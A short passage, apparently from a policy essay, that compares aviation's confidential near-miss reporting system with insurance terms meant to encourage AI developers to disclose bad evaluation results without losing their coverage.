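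Aviation has gone further to encourage candour. CSIS describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. The system removes identifying details from reports and gives the people who file them limited protection from enforcement. Each year, pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports about near misses that regulators would otherwise never see.

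An insurer can promise not to cancel the policy over a bad result that the developer reports within ten days, although it cannot make its own customer anonymous. The policy could set the extra premium for each kind of result in advance, or exclude the affected model until the developer fixes the problem. The insurer would keep its right to rescind the policy if the developer lied in its application, and could refuse claims arising from a result that the developer deliberately concealed.
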